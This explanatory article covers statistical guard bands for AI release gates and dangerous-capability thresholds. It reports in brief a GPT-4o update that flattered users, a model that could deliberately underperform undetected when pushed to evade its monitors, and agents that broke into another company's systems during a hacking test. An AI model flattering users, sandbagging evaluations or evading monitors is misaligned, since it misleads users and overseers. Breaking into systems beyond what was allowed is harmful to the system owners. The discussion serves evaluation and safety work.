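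A tolerance band centred on recent scores will also follow a slow decline, which is another form of the accumulated-tolerance problem. MongoDB's first automatic check dealt with this by comparing each result with the previous run, a run from a week earlier and the last stable release.

### Finding a lasting shift

That first check raised an alert when a result changed by more than a set percentage, usually 10%. Up to 99% of the alerts were false, depending on how one counts. Some tests fluctuated by more than 10% on their own, while others had real changes much smaller than that, so no single threshold could suit both. The company replaced the check with change-point detection, which searches a whole series of results for points where their distribution changed.

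The algorithm tries every place where it could cut the series in two. For each cut, it takes twice the average distance between scores on opposite sides and subtracts the average distance within each side. It then multiplies the result by mn/(m + n), where m and n are the numbers of scores on the two sides. Suppose a frozen copy of the support assistant scores 90, 91, 90, 88, 87 and 88 in six successive weeks. Scores on opposite sides of the middle differ by 2.67 points on average and scores on the same side by 0.67, so the middle cut gets

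(2 × 2.67 − 0.67 − 0.67) × (3 × 3)/(3 + 3) = 6.0.

Cutting after the second or fourth score gives only 2.7, so the middle is the best candidate. To see whether 6.0 is unusual, the algorithm shuffles the scores many times and repeats the search. The three highest scores land together at one end in 2 of the 20 possible arrangements, so chance alone produces a value this large 10% of the time, and the evidence for a real change is weak. With four high scores followed by four low ones, the probability falls to 2 in 70, or 3%. When the algorithm accepts a cut, it searches each side for further ones.

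The newest result can therefore never be a change point, and MongoDB typically waited three to five days to find one. A change point can also move or disappear as new results arrive, so an engineer reviews each one before anyone acts on it. *Hunter* (2023) notes that these methods can also miss a regression that someone quickly reverts.

Analyzing scores over time can't replace a gate, because a team has to decide on a candidate the same day. It can find a shift that the gate let through, or one that happened without a release. But MongoDB's benchmarks ran every few hours or every day, while a team that tests only a new version each month would need four months to collect four scores after a shift.

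### False alarms in practice

Mozilla, which develops Firefox, uses a simpler method. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mozilla's system compares 12 to 24 measurements from before a code change with 12 from after it. The system raises an alert only if the averages differ by more than seven standard errors and by more than 2%. This keeps the allowance for noise (seven standard errors) separate from the tolerance (2%), which many release gates fail to do.

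Requiring seven standard errors is strict. With 12 runs on each side, a change must reach 7 × √(2/12), or 2.9, run-to-run standard deviations, so a lasting drop of 2 points in the running example would usually go undetected.

Even so, some alerts were false. In the year to May 2024, the system produced 3,912 groups of alerts. Engineers confirmed 2,203 of them, dismissed 488 as false and left 1,221 undecided. The false groups were 12.5% of the total, or 18% of those that engineers either confirmed or dismissed. One of them took an engineer about four working days to investigate. In 266 groups (6.8%), an engineer had added at least one regression that the system missed. That figure excludes regressions that the engineers also missed.

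Experts also disagree about what counts as a change. Besbes and colleagues asked Mozilla's engineers to mark the changes in 174 series of measurements. Everyone who saw the same series agreed on only 24% of the marks, and no colleague agreed with another 22%. Judged against these marks, most alternative methods found more changes than Mozilla's method but raised more false alarms. Letting several methods vote gave a better balance.

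At Meta, most false alarms came from real but brief shifts. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that watches about 800,000 measures of the company's running software. In one month, on one platform, its statistical test found 3.96 million change points, and 99.7% of them went away by themselves. Typical causes were server failures, maintenance and surges in traffic. The system therefore waits, often for several hours, to see whether a shift lasts.

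After this and other filters, 217 reports reached developers that month. The developers explicitly judged 70 of them, 49 as real and 21 as false. They marked most of the rest "resolved" without saying whether they were real or false, so the true share of false alarms is unknown. Yoon and colleagues also found it hard to choose a period of past data for comparison, because a temporary spike in the chosen period often made a real regression look normal.

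A release team can use the same waiting step when its frozen assistant scores unusually low, rerunning the test that evening and the next day before concluding that something has changed. This is safe for a reference system, whose quality is already known, but rerunning the test only for candidates that have just failed would be the retesting mistake described earlier.

### Nearly three years underground

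A guarded rule must still work when conditions change after the test. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, studied small neural networks that use a phone's magnetic sensor to locate a person in a mine. Ore in the rock distorts the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently in each place. The researchers trained the networks in an old German silver mine to recognise 95 classes, most of them a stretch of gallery combined with a walking direction. When they returned 34 months later with the unchanged networks and a phone that went on sale after the training, they could reach the locations for only 42 of the 95 classes.

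Their main score is precision. For each class, they take the share of the network's guesses naming it that are correct, and then average over the classes. Random guessing among the 42 would score 1/42, or 0.024. Training a network involves chance, so the researchers trained each configuration many times and looked at the 5% quantile, the score that 95% of the trainings exceed. Their rule allows a roll-out only if

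- the 5% quantile is more than k times the chance level, with k set to 5 or 10, and
- in at least 95% of trainings, less than 27.9% of the guesses name places that are no longer reachable.

The 27.9% is half of what random guessing over all 95 classes would produce, and this halving is the guard band. The first condition has no guard band because it compares an estimated quantile directly with the limit. Platte and colleagues calculate that a guarded version needs at least 59 training runs. The chance that all 59 score above the true 5% quantile is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so the worst of the 59 is a lower limit for that quantile with about 95% confidence.

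The table gives the results for the silver mine. Ten times the chance level was 0.105 on the original data and 0.238 on the new data.

| Configuration | Trainings | 5% quantile, original data | 5% quantile, 34 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 299 | 0.949 | 0.392 |
| C2 | 282 | 0.932 | 0.355 |
| C3 | 299 | 0.874 | 0.338 |
| C4 | 71 | 0.654 | 0.416 |
| C5 | 77 | 0.0003 | 0.0009 |

Only C1 and C4 received a full verdict on the later data. Both passed at five and at ten times chance, and their worst trainings, at 0.381 and 0.411, were still above 0.238. C2 and C3 also met the precision condition. C5 failed it because 34 of its 77 trainings collapsed into always naming the same place. C5 would have passed a test of its average with very high confidence, since the other 43 trainings raised its mean on the original data to 0.325.

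C1 passed even though its typical precision fell from 0.95 to 0.41, which means that in a typical place a user would now get a wrong location more often than a right one. It passed because the limit is a multiple of random guessing and isn't based on what a lost person needs. If the limit had been twenty times chance, or 0.476, every configuration would have failed.

No band based on the original repeats could have predicted the fall. C1's median and 5% quantile on the original data were only 0.004 apart, but the later scores were more than 0.5 lower. Results also varied little between trainings on the new data, while resampling the 42 classes moved C1's result by about 0.08 either way. The 299 trainings provide little information about other parts of the mine, and all the new data came from two walks.

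For one group of models, precision over all 95 classes fell by 47 points, but half of that drop came from the test rather than the networks, because the 53 unreachable classes counted as zero. Real changes in the magnetic patterns explain at most 23 points, and the researchers also had to reconstruct the positions of markers that had since been removed. The later test also used a different phone, so the study can't show how much of the decline is due to time alone.

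### A new scorer needs a new threshold

In the mine, the classes that the networks could be tested on had changed. In other cases the scorer changes, and the same score then means something different. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) compares six small models that decide when an assistant should interrupt a conversation with a hint. Each model works much like a release gate. It gives every pause in the conversation a score between 0 and 1, and the assistant speaks if the score reaches a threshold.

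The table shows the threshold each model needs for a given false-alarm rate. This rate is how often the assistant speaks when a pause needs no hint.

| Model | Threshold for 2% false alarms | Threshold for 10% |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.640 | 0.445 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.680 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.710 | 0.350 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.725 | 0.370 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.355 | 0.100 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.205 | 0.060 |

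The thresholds that give 2% false alarms differ between models by a factor of 3.5. A threshold of about 0.36 gives 2% false alarms with Gemma-3-1B and 10% with Llama-3.2-1B, so a developer who switched from Gemma to Llama without changing the threshold would get five times as many false alarms. Moving to a better model doesn't avoid the problem. RoBERTa-large was the best of the six models at telling the two kinds of pause apart, but its scores were the least accurate as probabilities, off by about 30 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for Gemma-3-1B.

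The same thing happens when a release team replaces its judge. The lenient judge described earlier gives an assistant with a true score of 90 an average of 91.8. Suppose a stricter judge accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The same assistant now averages

0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 10 = 86.0.

A team that kept its passing score at 91.8 would in effect require a true score of 96.4. Its noise band would also be wrong, because noise differs between judges.

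Talukder and Haque found new thresholds by trying 99 values on separate labelled data, and on average these performed almost as well as thresholds chosen on the test data itself. They had 26,410 labelled pauses. A release team may have only a few dozen past candidates of known quality, which is far too few to measure a 2% error rate directly, so it will usually have to convert the threshold by checking the new judge against human marks.

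### A model update that pleased its users

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had good test results and pleased its trial users, and only some expert testers had doubts. In an early explanation, OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, but it believed that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been holding flattery in check. One of the changes trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

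An allowance for unusually low scores would not have helped. In principle, a two-sided band could have flagged user approval if it rose unusually far, but OpenAI doesn't publish the figures, and most teams would welcome such a rise. A dedicated test for flattery might have caught the problem. But a new test has no record of past scores, so the team would first have had to run it several times on the old model to learn how much its results vary.

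OpenAI's main remedies were instead to add tests for flattery to its release process and to commit to blocking a launch over a problem with the model's behaviour, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the numbers look good.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

A few months later, users of Claude began complaining of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word fragment.

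Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks did not reveal the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company did not open an investigation until late August. It concluded that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations".

In the running example, a band could have done little at first. Suppose the team runs its 400 questions through the same servers as its customers. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests and makes every affected answer wrong, the average score falls from 90% to 89.3%. By the earlier formula, detecting this 0.7-point drop takes about 31 runs from before the fault and 31 from after it. In reality, many of the affected answers would still have been right, so the drop would have been smaller and harder to detect.

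A tolerance band could have caught the fault at its peak, when it affected 16% of requests. If it spoiled a quarter of the right answers it touched, the score would drop by 3.6 points, and most runs would fall below the band of 88 to 92. But the test would have had to run on the live service at the right time. A test before release would have missed the problem, because the routing became much worse after a change to the servers. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

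It also added a check for unexpected characters. A narrow check like this can be far more sensitive than a general score. A working system almost never puts Thai into an English answer, so the normal rate is near zero and hardly varies, and a handful of cases is enough to trigger an alert.

### The same complaint in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three more changes that made answers worse, this time mainly in its coding agent, Claude Code. Again, the first complaints were hard to tell from normal variation, and Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

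The first change, on 4 March, reduced how much the agent reasons by default. Anthropic's evaluations had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and Anthropic judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change a month later. A noise band is irrelevant here because the evaluations had detected the loss, and the mistake was tolerating it.

The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later step, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The change passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. Since the bug appeared only after an idle hour, a test of uninterrupted tasks could not detect it, even with repeated runs.

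The third, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep the agent's messages short. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the instructions one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

A band would have been most useful in this case, but only if Anthropic had run that evaluation before the launch. Whether a 3% drop stands out depends on the noise, which the company doesn't report. In the running example, a drop of 3 points is 1.9 standard errors with one run of each version on the same questions, and 3.3 with five runs of each. Anthropic also searched through many instructions and evaluations, which makes a chance drop more likely, but finding the same drop in two models makes chance a less convincing explanation.

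These accounts can show that a type of failure happens, and sometimes why, but not how common it is. Companies write them about problems that many users noticed, so they leave out bad versions that a gate stopped and small losses that nobody detected. They therefore don't show that evaluations usually miss regressions. The companies also describe their own mistakes in hindsight, and neither publishes the repeated scores that an outsider would need to check whether a band would have caught the problem. A record like Mozilla's is stronger evidence because it includes ordinary alerts as well as failures.

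### Noticing that a band has expired

A team can't rely on complaints to tell it that its band is out of date. It can instead keep two things fixed and test them on a schedule. One is a set of saved answers, which the judge marks again each time. The other is a frozen system, for instance an open model on the team's own machines, which answers the questions afresh. Comparing the two helps to locate a change:

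| Marks on the saved answers | Score of the frozen system | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No change that these checks can detect |
| Shifted | Shifted by a similar amount | The judge changed |
| Steady | Shifted | The test environment changed |
| Shifted | Steady | Two changes that cancel out |

If the product uses a model from an outside provider, the team should also rerun the oldest fixed version the provider still offers, because rerunning a model on the team's own machines won't reveal a change on the provider's side.

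Suppose the team runs the frozen system once a week and knows its long-run average score, and the scores have a run-to-run standard deviation of 1 point. An alarm set to sound when a score is more than 3 points from the average will sound falsely about once every 370 weeks. But it would take about 44 weeks on average to detect a lasting drop of 1 point.

A cumulative sum, which Meta's system also uses, detects a lasting drop sooner. Each week the team measures how far the score is below its average, subtracts half a point and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it becomes negative. The team investigates when the total passes 5. After a lasting drop of 1 point, the total grows by about half a point a week, so it passes 5 after roughly ten weeks. False alarms occur about once in 900 weeks. If the test ran daily, detection would take about ten days instead, provided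 that runs on neighbouring days are independent.

The spread needs a separate check because the noise can grow while the average stays the same. If the old standard deviation of 1.0 is reliable, five new runs with a standard deviation above 1.5 are evidence at the 5% level that the noise has increased. Five runs will detect a doubling of the noise only about two thirds of the time, so results on individual questions are a better guide when the team has them.

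An alarm is much easier to explain if the team has logged what it was running. For every score, the team should record the versions of the system, the judge, the judge's instructions, the questions and the software that runs the test, along with the resource limits and the time. Anthropic said in its 2025 postmortem that it had no clear way to connect users' reports with its recent changes. Platte and colleagues had a similar difficulty at a second mine. One training run of a configuration had scored 0.825, but 78 repeats had a median of 0.648 and varied little. The old logs did not record which data each test had used, so the researchers could not tell whether the first result was luck or came from a different test. They also found that two of their archived programs had multiplied some scores by 0.7 or 0.8 for no recorded reason.

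Before retiring the old judge or environment, the team should run the old and new setups side by side. With five runs of the frozen system in each setup, the difference between them is uncertain by about 1.2 points either way. Narrowing that to half a point takes 31 runs in each. For a change of judge, it takes less work to have both judges mark the same saved answers, because variation in the assistant's answers then doesn't affect the difference. If each judge's own noise is 0.6 points, 12 markings by each are enough to reach half a point.

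After changing the judge, the team starts a new record. MongoDB likewise calculates its statistics separately for each stable stretch between change points. The new record is short at first, so the bands are wider for a while after each change of judge. Sometimes a provider withdraws the old judge before the team can compare it with the new one. A set of answers marked by people is then the only fixed reference, so the team has to collect those marks in advance.

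## Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

AI developers also test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. A high score on these tests is a warning, unlike at the gates described so far. The developer releases the model with its ordinary safeguards if it scores below a danger threshold, but must strengthen them if it scores above. A false release therefore happens when the test underestimates the model's ability, so the guard band has to sit below the threshold, making the developer add the stronger safeguards before the score reaches it.

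### A margin below the threshold

Suppose a developer decides that a model able to complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks needs stricter safeguards, and the measured score has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the developer acts only on scores of 50% or more, a model whose true score is exactly 50% escapes half the time. With the same guard band as before, the alert belongs at

50 − 1.645 × 4 = 43.4%.

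A model at the threshold then scores below the alert only 5% of the time.

The alert also has to cover the period until the next test, because developers keep improving their models and users find better ways to use them. Suppose scores rise by 3 points a month and the developer tests every two months. A model with a true score of 44% today will reach 50% just as the next test is due, so today's test has to catch it. If T is the danger threshold, g the monthly gain, t the number of months between tests and σ the standard deviation, then

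alert = T − g × t − 1.645 × σ = 50 − 6 − 6.6 = 37.4%.

This causes more false alarms. A model with a true score of 34% sets off the alert about 20% of the time, even though it would need more than five months to reach the threshold. The developer could raise the alert level to 40.4% by testing every month, or to 40.7% by halving the standard deviation.

The rate of progress is often the hardest of these numbers to know. If scores are really rising by 6 points a month, a model at 38% today will reach 50% by the next test. An alert set at 37.4% would miss that model about 44% of the time, so it should have been set at 31.4%.

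Taking the best of several runs lets weak systems through an ordinary gate, but it is cautious here. If the 4-point standard deviation comes entirely from variation between runs, a model at the 50% threshold will reach it at least once in five runs 97% of the time, but a model at 44% will also do so 29% of the time. Averaging the five runs and setting the alert at 47.1%, with no allowance for progress, is more efficient. This catches a model at the threshold 95% of the time and raises a false alarm at 44% only 4% of the time.

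An average may still be the wrong number to compare with the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, includes tests by the security company Irregular. Astra solved 9 of 10 long hacking scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The first figure matters more if an attacker can keep trying. If the threshold were 75%, Astra would be above it on the first figure and below it on the second, so the developer has to decide in advance which one to use.

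### How developers and regulators write the margin

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to this calculation, though only in words. It sets out "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. It also defines alert thresholds, designed to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between an alert threshold and a critical level, which Google DeepMind calls a safety buffer, serves the same purpose as g × t in the formula. The company says it may test more often or adjust the alerts if progress makes the buffer inadequate. It gives no size for the buffer, and an alert can depend on expert opinion as well as scores.

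If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google DeepMind judges that it is still far from the critical level and that the risks are acceptable, the response may include updating the threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was badly placed, but a developer that raises it every time a model reaches it effectively has no buffer.

Anthropic used to specify a numerical buffer for its tests of dangerous capabilities. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for the tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the danger threshold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied on observation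 and rough predictions instead.

Anthropic then dropped the sixfold figure, explaining in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to specify the buffer's size precisely. The figure referred to an increase in effective compute and was never an allowance for noisy scores. To convert it into points on a test, Anthropic would have needed to know how much that increase would raise the score, which it couldn't predict.

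The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, sets no numerical margin around its thresholds. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that discusses whether its models have crossed each one. Some thresholds do contain numbers. For example, one way to cross the threshold for automated research is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold at double the pace. Anthropic has to compare the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and nobody can observe that expected pace directly. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, and says it has been difficult to apply.

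OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also defines its levels in words. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones. OpenAI gives numbers in its system cards, where many individual tests have an "indicative threshold". In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would extend the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment.

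The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a severe risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible gains in capability after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment and the chance that people will get around the safeguards. The code doesn't give a numerical size for the margin, but it mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which is the closest any of these documents comes to basing a margin on past errors.

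| Rules | Form of the margin | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Alerts below each critical level | Not given | Judgement and the pace of progress |
| Anthropic, 2023 (replaced) | Buffer before the danger threshold | 6 times effective compute | Scale of training |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Reasoned case in a risk report | Not given | Judgement |
| OpenAI, 2025 and 2026 | Scores compared directly with indicative thresholds | Not given | Expert scores, surveys and judgement |
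| EU code, 2025 | Safety margin in the criteria for acceptable risk | Not given | The company's own justification |

None of these margins comes from the measured spread of repeated scores.

### A guard band for four biology tests

OpenAI publishes enough detail to show what a guard band would change. The table covers the four tests OpenAI uses for High capability in biology. The alerts treat each question as an independent draw and allow for total random error in a single run, but not for progress. In the adjusted score, OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer.

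| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Alert with guard band | Astra's score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 26.8% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 46.1% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 71.5% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 30.1% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the test of published protocols, both of Astra's scores are below the threshold, but its adjusted score is less than a point below the alert. Any allowance for progress would trigger the alert. This result mattered little because OpenAI already applies its High safeguards for biology, but it could matter a lot for a model whose other results were also borderline.

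The thresholds are uncertain too. For the two tests based on lab protocols, OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of expert scores, which is the score that four fifths of experts don't exceed. It estimated this from 19 scientists for the published protocols and 12 for the unpublished ones. If 12 experts are a random sample, there is about a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that even their highest score is below the true 80th percentile. With 19 experts, a 95% interval for the true figure runs from the 12th-lowest score to the highest, and running the model more times doesn't narrow it.

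For Critical capability in biology, OpenAI has less evidence on which to base its thresholds. It set three of the new ones partly from a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says that setting them is difficult and that it expects to change the method. On one test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the threshold is 0.60, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Astra scored 0.40, and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.35. OpenAI reports the higher score, which is the cautious choice for a dangerous capability. That score is well below the threshold, by 0.20, but nobody knows whether danger starts at 0.60.

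### When testers draw out too little

Astra's two scores for tacit knowledge are 27 points apart. It answered 63.3% of the questions correctly, equivalent to 38 out of 60, and refused or avoided the equivalent of another 16. Counting those 16 as correct gives 90%, which is probably too generous. If Astra had answered them as accurately as the other 44, it would have scored 38/44, or 86%, still above the 80% threshold. The raw score of 63.3% is below even the alert with a guard band.

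This is an example of under-elicitation, which happens when testers fail to draw out everything a model can do. Causes include refusals, weak prompts, poor tools and too little computing time. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best, but it judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low.

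Repeated runs don't reveal the problem, because the same prompts and tools limit the model every time. Suppose a model could complete 52% of the hacking tasks in the earlier example, but averages only 42% with the testers' setup. A single run then has a 36% chance of triggering an alert set at 43.4%, purely because of noise. If the 4 points of noise come entirely from variation between runs, averaging 16 runs and raising the alert level to match the reduced noise cuts that chance to almost zero.

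The remedy is the same as for a lenient judge, a separate allowance for the error. If u is the most that testers might be missing, then

alert = T − u − g × t − 1.645 × σ.

With u at 10 points, the alert in the example falls from 37.4% to 27.4%. An alert that low would flag many harmless models, so u is worth trying to measure. The developer can give a separate team more time and better tools and see how far the score rises. It can also test a version of the model trained not to refuse, as OpenAI does for its Critical tests in biology. Both methods give only a lower limit for u, because someone else might raise the score further.

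How large u should be depends on who might use the model. Google DeepMind notes that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than it does when assessing risk, so evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect any other group to try significantly harder than its own staff. That exception is plausible for a large AI company, which can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work.

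A model could also hide its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors in tests, the model could deliberately underperform without detection. This doesn't show that Astra sandbagged in its capability evaluations, but it does make a clean monitoring record weaker evidence that a low score reflects the model's real ability.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

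OpenAI applied stricter safeguards to Astra before it knew whether the model had crossed the threshold for Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model can meet the definition by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and monitored all uses of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

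Further tests confirmed the suspicion, and on 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. The system card, published two days later, confirms that the company had tightened its safeguards once it determined that Astra "might reach" that level. If the alert had required proof, the model would have remained under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

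Acting early was expensive for OpenAI. The company estimates that its expanded monitoring uses additional computing power equal to about 20% of the amount it monitors, and says the new security requirements were very costly and greatly delayed its research. Some of that work followed an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. If later tests had cleared Astra, part of the expense would have been due to a false alarm.

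"Cannot rule out" works like a non-inferiority test, so a noisier test makes stricter safeguards more likely. If the standard deviation in the hacking example doubles to 8 points, the alert threshold falls from 37.4% to 30.8%. No test can rule anything out with complete certainty, so unless the developer states how much confidence it requires, "cannot rule out" could mean a 1% chance of danger or a 40% chance.

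In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to what its policy would have required above the threshold. This resembles an intermediate verdict, in which a borderline result triggers some but not all of the stricter requirements.

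### One number or several lines of evidence

Critics object that such decisions leave too much to the companies. One commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it specifies no level of assurance. In the hacking example, the level of assurance is the 95% chance of catching a model at the threshold. Another commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the latest changes but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. OpenAI's figures also partly support the criticism that some thresholds lie within measurement uncertainty. Under the published protocols, chance alone could produce a gap of about 8 or 9 points between score and threshold.

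GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. A company under such a commitment has a strong reason to interpret a borderline score favourably, and a margin fixed in advance would make this harder.

Companies reply that a fixed number can be precise and still wrong. When Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, it argued that such tests may miss new risks or be far stricter than the real danger requires, and that its most accurate tests change too often to write into a policy. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the company could always revise its policy, although readers could easily think it had bound itself. A numerical margin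 wouldn't bind the company either if it could change the margin after seeing a score.

Astra's results show why a single test would have been a poor guide. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, but OpenAI thought it might have remembered some of the answers, so the company built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a real browser. It produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. OpenAI had to weigh these results against each other, and a formula for run noise would not have shown how to do that.

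In this case, judgement led to a stricter decision, but it could also have led to a more lenient one, since someone who wanted to release Astra under weaker safeguards could have pointed to Irregular's result. A developer can reduce that risk by setting an alert threshold and its margin in advance, and applying stricter safeguards whenever a score reaches the threshold. Experts can impose the safeguards earlier if other evidence worries them, but they need new evidence and a written explanation to lift them. Decisions can then still draw on several lines of evidence, while an inconvenient score becomes harder to explain away.

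### A limit on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a single, very precise number that measures how well a model predicts text.

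To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text it hasn't seen and records the probability p that it assigned to each word fragment that actually came next. Then

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8. Better predictions lower the perplexity, so the dangerous values are below the limit and the guard band has to be above it.

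The guard band could be very narrow, because a test text can contain millions of fragments. If −ln p has a standard deviation of 2 and the text contains a million independent fragments, the average has a standard error of 0.002, which makes the perplexity uncertain by about 0.2%. Neighbouring fragments aren't independent, so the error would be larger, but a longer text would reduce it. Companies would also have to agree on the text and a common unit, such as perplexity per character, since their models divide words into fragments differently.

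Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This means rewarding a model for completing tasks, which can make it much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep increasing its model's abilities this way.

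If Kaplan is right, the measure has little random error but a systematic error that grows as companies adapt to the limit. The same perplexity would then correspond to a more dangerous model each year. Developers would still need to test directly for dangerous abilities such as hacking, even though the scores on those tests are much noisier.
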